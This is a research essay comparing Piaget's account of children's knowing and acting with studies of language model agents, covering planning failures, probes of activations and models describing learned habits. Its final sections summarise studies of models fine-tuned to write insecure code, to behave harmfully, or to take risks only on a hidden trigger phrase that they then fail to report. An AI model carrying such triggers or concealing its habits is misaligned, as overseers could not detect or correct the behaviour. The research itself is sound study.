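Anybody can work out the best move in a grid, but in most jobs a bad result could mean either that the agent misread the situation or that it read the situation correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish the two. A model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six things can go wrong, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a change in demand, but the model sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week, it must write down its reasons before its order goes through.

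To measure how well it responds, Deb and Krishnan needed a reference player to compare it with. Suppose a player who can see that the port is blocked spends $7,000 and the model spends $8,500. Some of the $1,500 is the price of not knowing about the port, and there is no way to tell how much. They therefore wrote a reference player that receives exactly the same symptoms as the model. It updates the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest option. A second program ignores the symptoms and tops up the stock to a fixed level every week. The model's skill is

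skill = (*C*base − *C*agent) / (*C*base − *C*ref)

where *C*base is the cost run up by the program that ignores symptoms and *C*ref is the cost run up by the reference player. In one run these were $9,101 and $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives it a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the comparison is still not perfectly fair. The reference player has the true probabilities with which problems start and end, while the models got only a general description.

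Four models each played 50 games, finishing in July 2026:

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four usually named a problem within a week of its start, but two of them did worse on average than a program that ignored the symptoms.

The detection figures are less impressive than they look because they don't count false alarms. A model that listed all six problems every week would score 100 per cent. The two models with the lowest skill were also the quickest to name problems, and Deb and Krishnan's reading of their records suggests they spent too much on protection. This may be because they identified problems too readily.

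The researchers also counted how often a model ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly named a problem. In the games with long-lasting trouble, this happened in 34 to 43 per cent of such weeks. But across all games, the models ran out less often in troubled weeks when they had missed the problem than when they had named it, presumably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. Deb and Krishnan point this out and decline to rank the models by this measure.

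One of their examples suggests that "knowing-doing gap" is the wrong name for at least some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly diagnosed a blocked port. When the warehouse was empty, it noted that 104 units were on their way and wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". It ordered nothing, although the blocked port was holding up the units it was counting on. The model acted on its conclusion, but it had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct diagnosis.

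In the button game, by contrast, the model worked out which button to press but pressed a different one. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning before it acts could catch Sonnet's mistake, which is written there, but not the button mistake, which appears only in the action.

### Doing the right thing after giving the wrong answer

If language models simply reversed the child's order, they would seldom act well on something they describe badly. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do so quite often. The researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed tools, such as web search or a weather service, some needed none, and some needed them for only one part. In one condition, the model could not carry out the task and had to say which tools it would need. In the other, it had the tools and did the task. The researchers then sorted the results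 by whether the model's answer was right and whether its behaviour was right.

For tasks that needed no tool, such as translating or summarising a text, some of the percentages were:

| Model | Answer right, action right | Answer right, action wrong | Answer wrong, action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 6 | 23 | 15 | 56 |
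| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3 | 42 | 8 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 6 | 2 | 39 | 53 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 5 | 20 | 14 | 62 |

GPT-5 fits the view that models say the right thing but act wrongly. Qwen3-235B without reasoning looks more like a child who crawls well but describes crawling wrongly. In 39 per cent of these tasks, it said it needed a tool and then completed the task without one.

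The wording of the test may have produced some of this. A model asked to list the tools a task requires may assume that it requires some. Calling a tool needlessly is also a minor error. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided needless calls in only about 11 per cent of the tasks that needed no tool, but it still completed 96 per cent of those tasks.

On tasks that did need tools, reasoning could nearly close the gap between answering and acting. Li and colleagues measure this gap by subtracting the percentage of "answer wrong, action right" cases from the percentage of "answer right, action wrong" cases. For Qwen3-235B, the gap was 42.58 points without reasoning and 1.96 with it. However, DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it acts, and its gap was 44.51 points.

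In the other tasks, reasoning mostly changed the kind of mistake. On mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both the answer and the action wrong 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 50 per cent with it. But the share of tasks in which it answered correctly and then acted wrongly rose from 1 to 13 per cent. The table shows this share also rising for both models on tasks that needed no tool, where reasoning made them better at saying that they didn't need one but they still used it.

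Choosing whether to use a tool is very different from describing a place, but the study shows that the gap can go in either direction, sometimes in the same model on different tasks.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

This kind of gap can appear without any environment. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) described what they called "Potemkin understanding". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a model may correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then fail to use one in a way that no person who could explain it would.

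People can also state rules that they apply badly, and van Duijn and colleagues give chess as an example. But a person who can explain a rhyme scheme has nearly always heard some rhymes, so a teacher can reasonably take the explanation as a sign that the pupil could finish a verse. A model might have learned the explanation from textbooks, which would make that inference much weaker.

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons for gaps between knowing and doing. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability but use it only when something in the prompt calls for it. Or it may contain the right information, but that information may not be connected to the part of the process that selects an action. The evidence so far doesn't consistently favour one of these. Gemma 2 did much better once somebody made it try every button, which suggests it had an ability it wasn't using.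 Claude Sonnet 5's trouble with the blocked port looks more like a lapse in planning.

### Late skills before early ones

Other research compares the order in which abilities appear. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, put 1,503 questions about pictures and videos to 230 models. The questions covered twelve abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages of development. GPT-4o scored 97 per cent on using tools and 85 per cent on understanding people's intentions, slightly above the human scores of 92 and 82. It scored 43 per cent on seeing a scene from somebody else's position, compared with 92 for humans.

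These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and they didn't all have the same profile. QVQ-72B-Preview, for example, scored 83 per cent on perspective-taking but 31 per cent on intentions, which is closer to the child's order.

A more recent study, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the same pattern. It tested how well 22 models reason about people's minds, using four-choice questions about written stories. Six of the tasks were arranged in the order children usually master them. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early model, scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 per cent in that order, so it did best on the task children master last. GPT-5.1 did well on most of the six. It scored 96 per cent on a late task about hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on an early one, which involves judging whether a person knows about something they have or haven't seen.

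Tong and colleagues call this a "developmental inversion". Part of the inversion probably comes from turning the tests into text. The first task in their sequence comes from an experiment in which an adult acts delighted by one food and disgusted by another, then holds out her hand for some. Eighteen-month-olds show they understand by giving her the food she likes, even if they prefer the other. A model has to read a story about this and pick an option. Guessing would give Qwen-7B-Chat about 25 per cent, but it scored 5 per cent, so something, possibly the wording, drew it to the wrong answers.

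In both studies, the models only answered questions, so a model could score 97 per cent on "tool use" without using a tool. The results therefore show an unusual order among the things models can describe, which is closer to a horizontal gap than a vertical one. They don't show that models can describe actions before they can perform them.

### Where the comparison with children breaks down

A child and a model go through steps that differ in several ways, and the claim that models reverse the child's order is accurate only if the two steps are the same for both.

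The claim that language models reverse the child's order is too simple. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) contrast "growing up" with "scaling up". Children have a basic grasp of objects, space and other people before they can talk, and they build language on it. Language models acquire their abilities from text, which Luo and colleagues suspect leaves complicated skills without simpler ones to support them. But developers now also train models on the results of the models' own actions, as Schmied and colleagues did, so a finished model may have learned some things by reading and others by trying. Van Duijn and colleagues note that even then, these results mostly reach the model as more text.

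Piaget also thought that children come to represent space partly because they want to tell other people about it. Conversation can't push a language model in the same way, because the model has no earlier, wordless skill to put into words. The people who wrote its training text had already put their own experience into words, so if the model describes a kitchen well, the description may reflect their experience of kitchens rather than any of its own.

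Unlike a child, a model also receives a written record from the surrounding program, which may include a picture of the whole environment. When asked whether there is a wall to its left, gpt-oss-20b could check the grid. A child has to describe her walk to school from memory, so her description is evidence of what she remembers. To get comparable evidence from an agent, an examiner would have to remove the record before asking. Most agents would then have no information to answer from, because what they have seen is stored in the record and not in the network.

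A child describes her route with her voice and walks it with her legs, so Piaget could suppose that the knowledge guiding her legs was not yet in a form she could express. A language model generates its descriptions and its moves with the same network, and it outputs each move as a word, such as "LEFT". If it describes a move correctly but fails to make it, the cause can't be that its knowledge is in the wrong format for acting. The difference between its descriptions and its moves has to come from the text before each answer and the habits that text triggers.

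Morton and Munakata's simulated children had this kind of problem because their old habit of sorting by colour was stronger than the memory behind their correct answers. Real three-year-olds also say the right thing and do the wrong one, so the mistake isn't unique to language models and doesn't require learning from text. Gemma 2's preference for buttons it had already pressed might be a similar habit.

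Finally, a child's gap normally closes as she gets older and her memory improves, and by the age of nine or ten she can draw the map. A language model's network changes only when somebody trains it further, and its successor may be better or worse. In the tool study, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed no tool in 94 per cent of the tasks that needed none, while the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 68 per cent. Among the 230 models that answered questions about pictures, the larger ones were generally worse at perspective-taking. "Reversed décalage" would therefore be a misleading name for the gap in language models, because it implies a delay and nothing ensures that this gap will close.

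### Places that no text describes

A defender of Piaget could accept all this and still expect action to come before description in environments that are new to the model. A model's head start in describing comes from its training text, which covers kitchens and warehouses in general but not the layout of a building finished after training or the rules of a newly invented game. An agent has to work out both how to act in these environments and how to describe them. It might well find successful moves by trial and error and only later be able to state the rule behind them, as the children with the sling hit the box years before they could say where they let go.

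None of the experiments on the knowing-doing gap rules this out, because in each of them the model already had the relevant description. Gemma 2 could write out the UCB method, gpt-oss-20b had the grid in its prompt at every step, and the models running the import business had read an account of what could go wrong. This made it easy for the models to say the right thing, so only acting on it could fail. To find out which ability comes first, an experiment would have to start with an agent that can neither act well in the environment nor describe it, and test both abilities repeatedly as the agent gains experience.

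Even in such a place, a language model agent would start with an advantage over a child in describing what it had done. After one walk through the four-room flat, its record would contain lines such as "went east from the hall, arrived in the kitchen", which are already entries in a written map. The agent could list the doors it had used by copying those lines. It would have much more difficulty describing facts that no single line contains, such as that the four rooms form a square, or that a door sticks about three times in ten. If the child's order appears in language models at all, it is most likely to do so with facts of this kind, which an agent can come to rely on in its choices before it has put them into words.

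## Whether agents hold more than they report

If Piaget's view holds for AI agents, an agent learns to act in a place first and has to learn separately to describe it, so it should often have information that it can't produce when asked. But if an agent can act well without an internal map of the place, one that describes the place badly may have nothing more to report.

An externalization gap is a difference between the information an agent's performance or activations suggest it has and what it writes down when asked. Researchers look for one by comparing an agent's written map with its answers to questions about the same place, or its statements with what a probe decodes from its activations. In 2026 they reported gaps with both methods, but neither comparison was entirely fair.

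### Twelve objects in three rooms

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, had language models explore unfamiliar indoor scenes. Each scene had three connected rooms, and each room was a six-by-six grid containing four objects that faced north, south, east or west. The model was given the number of rooms and the names of the objects, but it had to discover the layout by turning, looking and moving to objects it could see. It had at most 20 steps and could stop earlier.

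In the text version, the model received short descriptions each time it looked, such as that a chair was "front-left" and "near". In the image version, it received a picture of the view from its position. Both versions used the same layouts.

The model then answered 27 questions, of nine kinds, for each of 100 scenes. Five kinds tested route knowledge, such as what the agent would see after a given series of moves. The other four tested survey knowledge, such as the order in which objects would appear straight ahead if the agent turned in a full circle and could see through walls. The researchers also had the model write a map, as structured text giving every object's coordinates and facing direction. They scored the map on object positions, directions between pairs of objects, and facing directions, then averaged the three scores.

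GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models tested. Three people also tried five scenes in each version. The scores, in per cent, were:

| | Text: GPT-5.2 | Text: Gemini 3 Pro | Text: humans | Images: GPT-5.2 | Images: Gemini 3 Pro | Images: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine kinds of question | 72.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 96.4 |
| Written map | 80.0 | 81.4 | – | 32.2 | 52.1 | – |

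People found the images easier than the text, but the models did much worse with them. In the image version, the facing directions in the models' maps were especially poor. GPT-5.2 got 20 per cent right and Gemini 3 Pro got 32 per cent, while guessing would get about 25 per cent.

Some of these errors come from poor exploration. When a program did the exploring and the models only read its record, GPT-5.2's score on the text questions rose from 72.0 to 90.4 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81.5 to 86.5. GPT-5.2 tended to head for any door it noticed before it had finished exploring the room it was in. If an agent leaves an object off the map because it never looked at it, the omission isn't evidence that the agent knows more than it reports.

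### Two checks on the written map

In the first of two checks on how the written map relates to the answers, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the true map before asking the questions. Both models then scored about 95 per cent, in text and with images. The map format can therefore hold nearly all the information the questions require, and the models can use a good map when given one.

Zhang and colleagues then made each model write its own map before answering. The models did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The researchers infer an externalization gap, meaning that the model's internal picture of the rooms is richer or more accurate than the map it writes.

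They still consider the written map a useful sign of what the model knows, because models did better on the questions in scenes where their maps were better. The correlation between the two was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro in text, and 0.57 and 0.65 with images. Squaring these figures shows that map quality statistically accounts for between 17 and 42 per cent of the variation in success on the questions.

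Zhang and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't show that the map causes the answers. If the agent explores a scene badly, both scores will fall, whether or not the answers depend on a map. One of the nine kinds of question also asks for the coordinates of all the objects, so part of the correlation is between two versions of the same map-writing task.

### Does the model need to hold a map at all?

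The result of the second check has a simpler explanation. The model still has the full record of its exploration when it answers, so it may work out each answer from that record without having a map of the rooms.

In the text version, the questions use the same terms as the record. Suppose the agent looks around from the chair and reads that the lamp is "front-left" and "slightly far". If a question asks where the lamp is from the chair, the model can nearly copy the answer. To put the lamp on a map, it has to choose a single cell, although "slightly far" covers anything from four to eight cells away. To answer from the map, it then has to convert the positions of the chair and lamp back into a direction and a distance. Each conversion can introduce an error, so a model that writes a map first may do worse even if it never held a better map than the one it wrote.

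GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are also reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that answers "directly" may therefore first sketch the positions of the two or three objects it needs. That sketch would be better than the full map for that question, but the model would have made it while answering.

The question about coordinates gives some further evidence:

| Score in per cent | Text: GPT-5.2 | Text: Gemini 3 Pro | Text: humans | Images: GPT-5.2 | Images: Gemini 3 Pro | Images: humans |
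|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of all objects | 77.9 | 81.0 | 66.6 | 43.4 | 63.5 | 93.4 |
| All nine kinds of question | 72.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 96.4 |

The models did about as well on coordinates as on the other questions. They would probably have done much worse on coordinates if they had good maps that they couldn't write down. The humans did show such a gap in the text version, where coordinates were their worst task. They got every coordinate right when they had instruments such as protractors and compasses, so they had the information but lacked a precise way to work out the positions. This comparison is rough because only three people took part and the nine kinds of question are not equally hard.

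Zhang and colleagues also asked for a map after every exploration step. In text, the position a model gave for an object it had already seen became less accurate from one step to the next in about a third of the checks. They interpret this as the model overwriting correct beliefs, but it would also happen if the model had no lasting map and worked out a new one from the record each time.

A better test would use the models' mistakes. If a model has a single map with the lamp two cells too far east, its answers about the lamp should all be wrong in the same way. A researcher could find the layout that best fits a model's answers to the other eight kinds of question and compare it with the map the model writes. Vafa and colleagues used a similar method to reconstruct a city map from a model's taxi directions. If the layout fitted nearly all the answers and was more accurate than the written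 map, that would be good evidence of an externalization gap. If the answers contradicted each other, the model was probably working them out one at a time. Twenty-four such questions per scene may be too few to place twelve objects, so the researcher might need to ask more.

### An ordered log beats a map

In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether language models need a map to answer questions about a layout. They turned small areas of 15 cities into grids of 20 × 20 cells containing roads, intersections and places such as cafés. An agent travelled from place to place, seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It then answered 24 multiple-choice questions per city about directions, distances, which places were close together, which areas were crowded, and which route was shortest.

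The researchers varied the form in which the agent's experience was available when it answered. One form was the plain dialogue of the exploration. Another was an ordered log, which listed the places and intersections the agent had visited, what was visible at each, and the routes between them. The third was a graph of which places connect to which, and the fourth was a map with estimated positions and the shapes of the roads. The percentages of correct answers were:

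| | Plain dialogue | Ordered log | Graph | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 78 | 49 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Claude 4.5 | 67 | 78 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen-3 | 61 | 62 | 52 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44 | 56 | 42 | 52 |

All five models did best with the log. The map worked well for choosing the shortest route, where GPT-5.2 scored 93 per cent with it and 50 per cent with the plain dialogue. But it was bad for questions about distance, which Gemini 2.5 Pro got right 52 per cent of the time with the map and 97 per cent with the log.

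This makes it more plausible that the models in *Theory of Space* answered from their records. It doesn't show that maps are a poor form of memory for language models, since the true map raised those models' scores to 95 per cent. The maps in Wei and colleagues' experiment contained only about a third as much data as the logs, and their positions were estimates. The researchers designed all the structured memories, and the models didn't write the maps, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent can record what it has learned.

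Rearranging the record of GPT-5.2's journey was enough to raise its score from 44 to 78 per cent, although the agent had made the same kind of journey in both cases. An agent may therefore "hold" information, in the sense that its record contains it, and still fail to report it because it reads the record badly. This differs from the gap Piaget described, in which the child has mastered the layout in action but has no record to consult.

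As with the taxi models, training affects whether a network has a map to report. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares small networks that learned to navigate grids. A linear probe could recover the coordinates of locations from the network trained on foraging, with an R² of about 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. The networks trained on shortest paths had no such clear layout.

### Reading an opponent's habits

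In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared language models' verbal reports with the information in their activations. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on games in which players must infer hidden information.

In the first game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B. The model sees the payoffs and all past choices, and has to infer the opponent's fixed habit, such as choosing A 70 per cent of the time. The second game is a simple form of poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third is a party game called The Chameleon. Every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player says one related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

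The researchers tested five facts: the opponent's habit, the Nash equilibrium of the first game, an opponent's card in poker, the secret word, and the chameleon's identity. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing hers alone. It isn't hidden, but the model has to calculate it from the payoffs.)

For each fact, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose its action. They trained a linear probe to predict the fact on 65 per cent of the games, used 15 per cent to choose the probe's settings, and tested it on the rest. They then gave the model the same account of the game and asked it to state the fact in words, without letting it reason first.

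In four of the five cases, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer. The model's answers were sometimes hardly better than always naming the most common value.

The probe may have computed the answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. The activations contain traces of the whole prompt, including the past choices, so a probe could count the A's. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw game information: the payoffs, the past choices and the round number. It predicted the opponent's habit almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success there is little evidence of what the model had computed. It predicted the Nash equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did much better. The same was true in a variant where the model had to identify which of two types of opponent it was facing.

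This control makes the result considerably stronger, though the researchers ran it only on Llama 3.1 70B and only in the first game. A linear predictor can't calculate an equilibrium from raw payoffs because that requires multiplying and dividing them. A large network combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and the control doesn't rule out that some of those combinations would help a probe even if the network had learned nothing about games. A probe on a network of the same size with random weights would show how much they help.

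### Trained probes and untrained answers

The main objection to the comparison is that only the probe was trained on this task. In the first game, the researchers showed each probe the right answer for about 2,600 games. The model had to answer without seeing any solved examples.

A model can hold information that its answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, had to judge whether items were valid by answering YES or NO. It answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But its preference for YES tended to be stronger for valid items than for invalid ones. Ranking the items by the strength of this preference separated valid from invalid with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

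For example, the model's preference for YES over NO might be 3 for every valid item and 1 for every invalid one. Both numbers are above zero, so the model would always answer YES. Moving the dividing line from 0 to 2 would make every answer correct. A trained probe learns where to put the line from examples, but the model's answer uses a line at zero because nobody has told it to use a different one.

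The information had reached the model's output, so a researcher could find it without access to the model's activations. A researcher who compared a probe only with the model's final answers would find a gap of nearly 40 points and might wrongly conclude that the model was concealing what it knew.

The one exception in Sobotka and colleagues' results fits this objection. They couldn't train an ordinary linear probe on the secret words, so they compared the activations with the model's own numerical code for each candidate word. This was the only method that needed no training, and the only one that did worse than the model's answers. They reasonably attribute the result to the weakness of the method. Still, none of the five cases shows an untrained reading of the activations beating an untrained answer.

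Some of their other results count against the objection. They measured how quickly a probe learns to identify the opponent's type by counting the bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples saves few bits, because most of the answers must be sent before it becomes useful. In the best layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, the activations cut the number of bits by almost half, compared with about a sixth for gpt-oss-20b. A probe could therefore learn fairly easily to read the opponent's type from the two larger models' activations.

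Earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions about how much of the gap training explains. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributes most of the probes' advantage in question answering to better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In the same study, after GPT2-XL itself was trained on questions with their answers, it did better overall than a probe on the version without that training, although the probe remained 1.7 per cent more accurate on one set of yes-or-no questions. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) reports that training and recalibration improved models' answers about word meanings but didn't bring them up to the probes' level. These were small models by the standards of 2026. Together the two studies suggest that unequal training explains much of the gap but may not explain all of it.

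Training models to give answers that people like doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap in the games, though some have suggested that it could make what a model says differ from what it computes. Sobotka and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 from before this training, and in most cases the probes still did better than the answers.

### Which of the two is the agent's belief?

Sobotka and colleagues call what their probes recover "internal beliefs", by which they mean only the most accurate estimate a linear probe can find. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate. Their caution is necessary because, in another experiment in the same paper, probes trained on the same activations to predict what the model would *say* about the hidden fact usually did better than the probes that predicted the truth.

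So the activations contain both the model's wrong answer and the right one, and the wrong one is easier to find. The answer a probe recovers depends on which answers the researcher trains it on. Suppose the opponent chooses A 70 per cent of the time and the model would say 50 per cent. A probe trained on the truth may give 68 per cent, and one trained on the model's answers may give 51 per cent. It would be odd to call 68 per cent the model's real belief and 51 per cent a failure to express it, unless the model's actions depend more on the first estimate than on the second.

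To test whether the models acted on the better estimate, the researchers shifted the activations along the direction the probe had identified. In the first game, this moved the model's play towards the intended strategy in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so the estimate did influence play, but weakly.

They also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games by choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's habit. Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have achieved 96 per cent of the remaining improvement.

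The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds that models have valuable information they don't use, for two reasons. First, it counts any gain, however small. Second, the researchers averaged the model's payoff over the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 90 per cent would still gain by raising it to 100. They reached the same general conclusion when they used only the model's most likely action, so the averaging doesn't fully explain the result.

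The other weakness is that many of the games require no knowledge of the opponent. In the example printed in the paper, the model earns 4.2 or 4.4 points by choosing A and 9.6 or 7.9 by choosing B, depending on what the opponent does, so B is always better. Since the researchers drew the payoffs at random, in about half of all games one action will be better whatever the opponent does. A model that played badly in those games had failed to compare two pairs of numbers in its prompt, not to act on a belief about its opponent.

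The models were also biased towards the letter A. When A was the best reply, they often gave it a probability above 90 per cent, but when B was best, they gave it a much lower one. The bias stayed with the letter A after the researchers reversed the order of the actions.

The best reply to a model's stated estimate of its opponent would also have earned more than the model did. The poor play therefore shows a weak link between information and action, like the belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues measured in a grid, but it isn't evidence that the reports left information out.

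### What a fair comparison would need

*Inside-Out* (2025) counts a model as having hidden knowledge only if some score computed from the model's internal workings does better, by a clear margin, than every score computed from the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Nobody can try every probability-based score, but the standard rightly requires researchers to look for the best report the model can give before concluding that its activations contain more.

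The probe and the model should get the same help. If the probe learns from 2,600 solved games, the researcher should put some of them in the model's prompt or train the model on them. At the least, she should use them to correct the model's general preference for certain answers, such as YES or the letter A. If the probe still did better than the model after this, that would be much better evidence of an externalization gap.

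The comparison between a model's answer and a probe should also account for reasoning. A language model that has to answer at once can't write out a calculation, and people also find it hard to work out an equilibrium in their heads. The researcher could let the model reason, then compare its answer with probes from before and after the reasoning. The timing of the probe can make a large difference. When Okcu and colleagues decoded the exact position of gpt-oss-20b, their probe was right 35 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 13 per cent afterwards. The position was in the prompt throughout, so a probe can miss information that the model could read there.

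The agent should not be able to see the environment when the researcher starts asking questions. Arghal and colleagues used grids that the agent could see in full, partly because language model agents, including the most capable ones they tried, did badly when they could see only part of the grid. That was sensible for studying goals, but it let the agent look up its answers in the prompt. Even if the rooms are hidden, the agent still has its record of exploring them, so the researcher should also give a separate model only that record and ask it the same questions. If the separate model does as well, the agent's answers give no reason to think it held anything beyond the record.

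Sobotka and colleagues made part of this comparison with newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad before answering, estimated the hidden facts much more accurately in almost every case. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, made estimates about as accurate as those of the best of the three original models, or slightly better. It also acted on its estimates more consistently. In games with two actions, it would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own stated estimate in only 8.5 per cent of trials, but this rose to 28.1 per cent with three actions.

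Much of the gap in the original three models may therefore have come from making them answer immediately. The newer results can't settle this, because the models' reports have improved but a probe of their activations might also do better. Outsiders can't check, since the companies that run these models don't share the activations.

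## Whether an agent that learned by acting can come to describe what it learned

When researchers compare an agent's reports with its activations, the agent's prompt usually still contains the record of what it has seen, so it can look up its answers there. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples and so changes the network itself, can avoid this. A researcher can fine-tune a model on examples that show it doing something but never describe what it is doing, then ask for a description without the examples in its prompt. If the description is right more often than chance, the model must have drawn on what it learned in training.

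### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the positions of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing their names with code names such as "City 50337". Each city had about 5,000 examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between it and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example was enough to identify it. The researchers also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real ones.

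Afterwards the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time without first reasoning in writing. When it had to pick a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

A model might say "Paris" whenever it is asked about a mystery city, so Treutlein and colleagues counted how often it gave each answer to questions about the wrong code names. A model that picked one of the five cities at random would score 20 per cent on this measure. GPT-3.5 essentially failed without fine-tuning, even with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning had taught the model something that it didn't get from reading a sample of the same examples.

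The fine-tuned models were less accurate about distances to cities within 2,000 kilometres, probably because they had never had to produce such short distances. A model could therefore be better at describing a city than at estimating distances to it. For example, it could identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge how far it is from Brussels.

In another task, a model learned to apply rules better than it could identify them. It was trained to turn one number into another by one of two rules, such as subtracting 1 or multiplying by 3, using examples that didn't name the rules or show how many there were. It learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but did badly, though better than chance, when it had to pick the two rules from a list of five. When each rule had its own code name, models could write out most of the simple rules, so a name may give the network something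 to attach its knowledge to.

Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four tasks. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at what it had been trained to do, but it was better at describing what it had learned. So the ability to describe a skill depends on something besides how well the model has learned it, as Piaget would have expected.

### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

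In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe a habit they had learned from examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on choices between a gamble and a safer option, such as an even chance of a large reward or a smaller certain one. The choice was always the gamble, but the examples never labelled it as risky. When they later asked the models about themselves, the models said they were risk-seeking.

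Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with open-weight models and two further habits from the original study. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that fitted the training. Adjusting a single layer of each network gave these results:

| Habit | Model | Answers that fitted the habit |
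|---|---|---|
| Taking gambles | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85% |
| Getting another player to say "ring" without saying it first | Gemma 2 27B | 66% |
| The same game with "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% |

Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. However, they did take the change that made a model call itself risk-seeking, apply it to a model, and ask that model about its code. Only about a fifth of the answers described the code as insecure, so the change didn't make the model report whatever fault a questioner might suggest.

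Such descriptions can also change when the behavior changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it behave harmfully, and then on data that reversed the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first fine-tuning than they did before it or after the second.

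At least some of these results have a simple explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B so that the model would take or avoid risks. This added varying amounts of one fixed pattern to the model's activations, even when it was reading about the battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to avoid risks, the words most closely associated with the pattern included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained only a pattern of this kind and left the rest of the network unchanged, the model described itself just as well.

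They suggest that the network already had a concept of risk, which it used both to make choices and to describe them. Fine-tuning turned this concept up or down, and the choices and the self-description changed together. If so, the model can describe its choices without recoding a skill or noticing what it has been choosing, because the skill was already connected to words.

This also suggests where descriptions should fail. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had more success with a similar task, so the failure isn't inevitable. The training method also matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one early layer on the rule 3*x* + 2, the model could often identify the rule, but when they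 fine-tuned every layer, it almost never could.

### Training that takes words away

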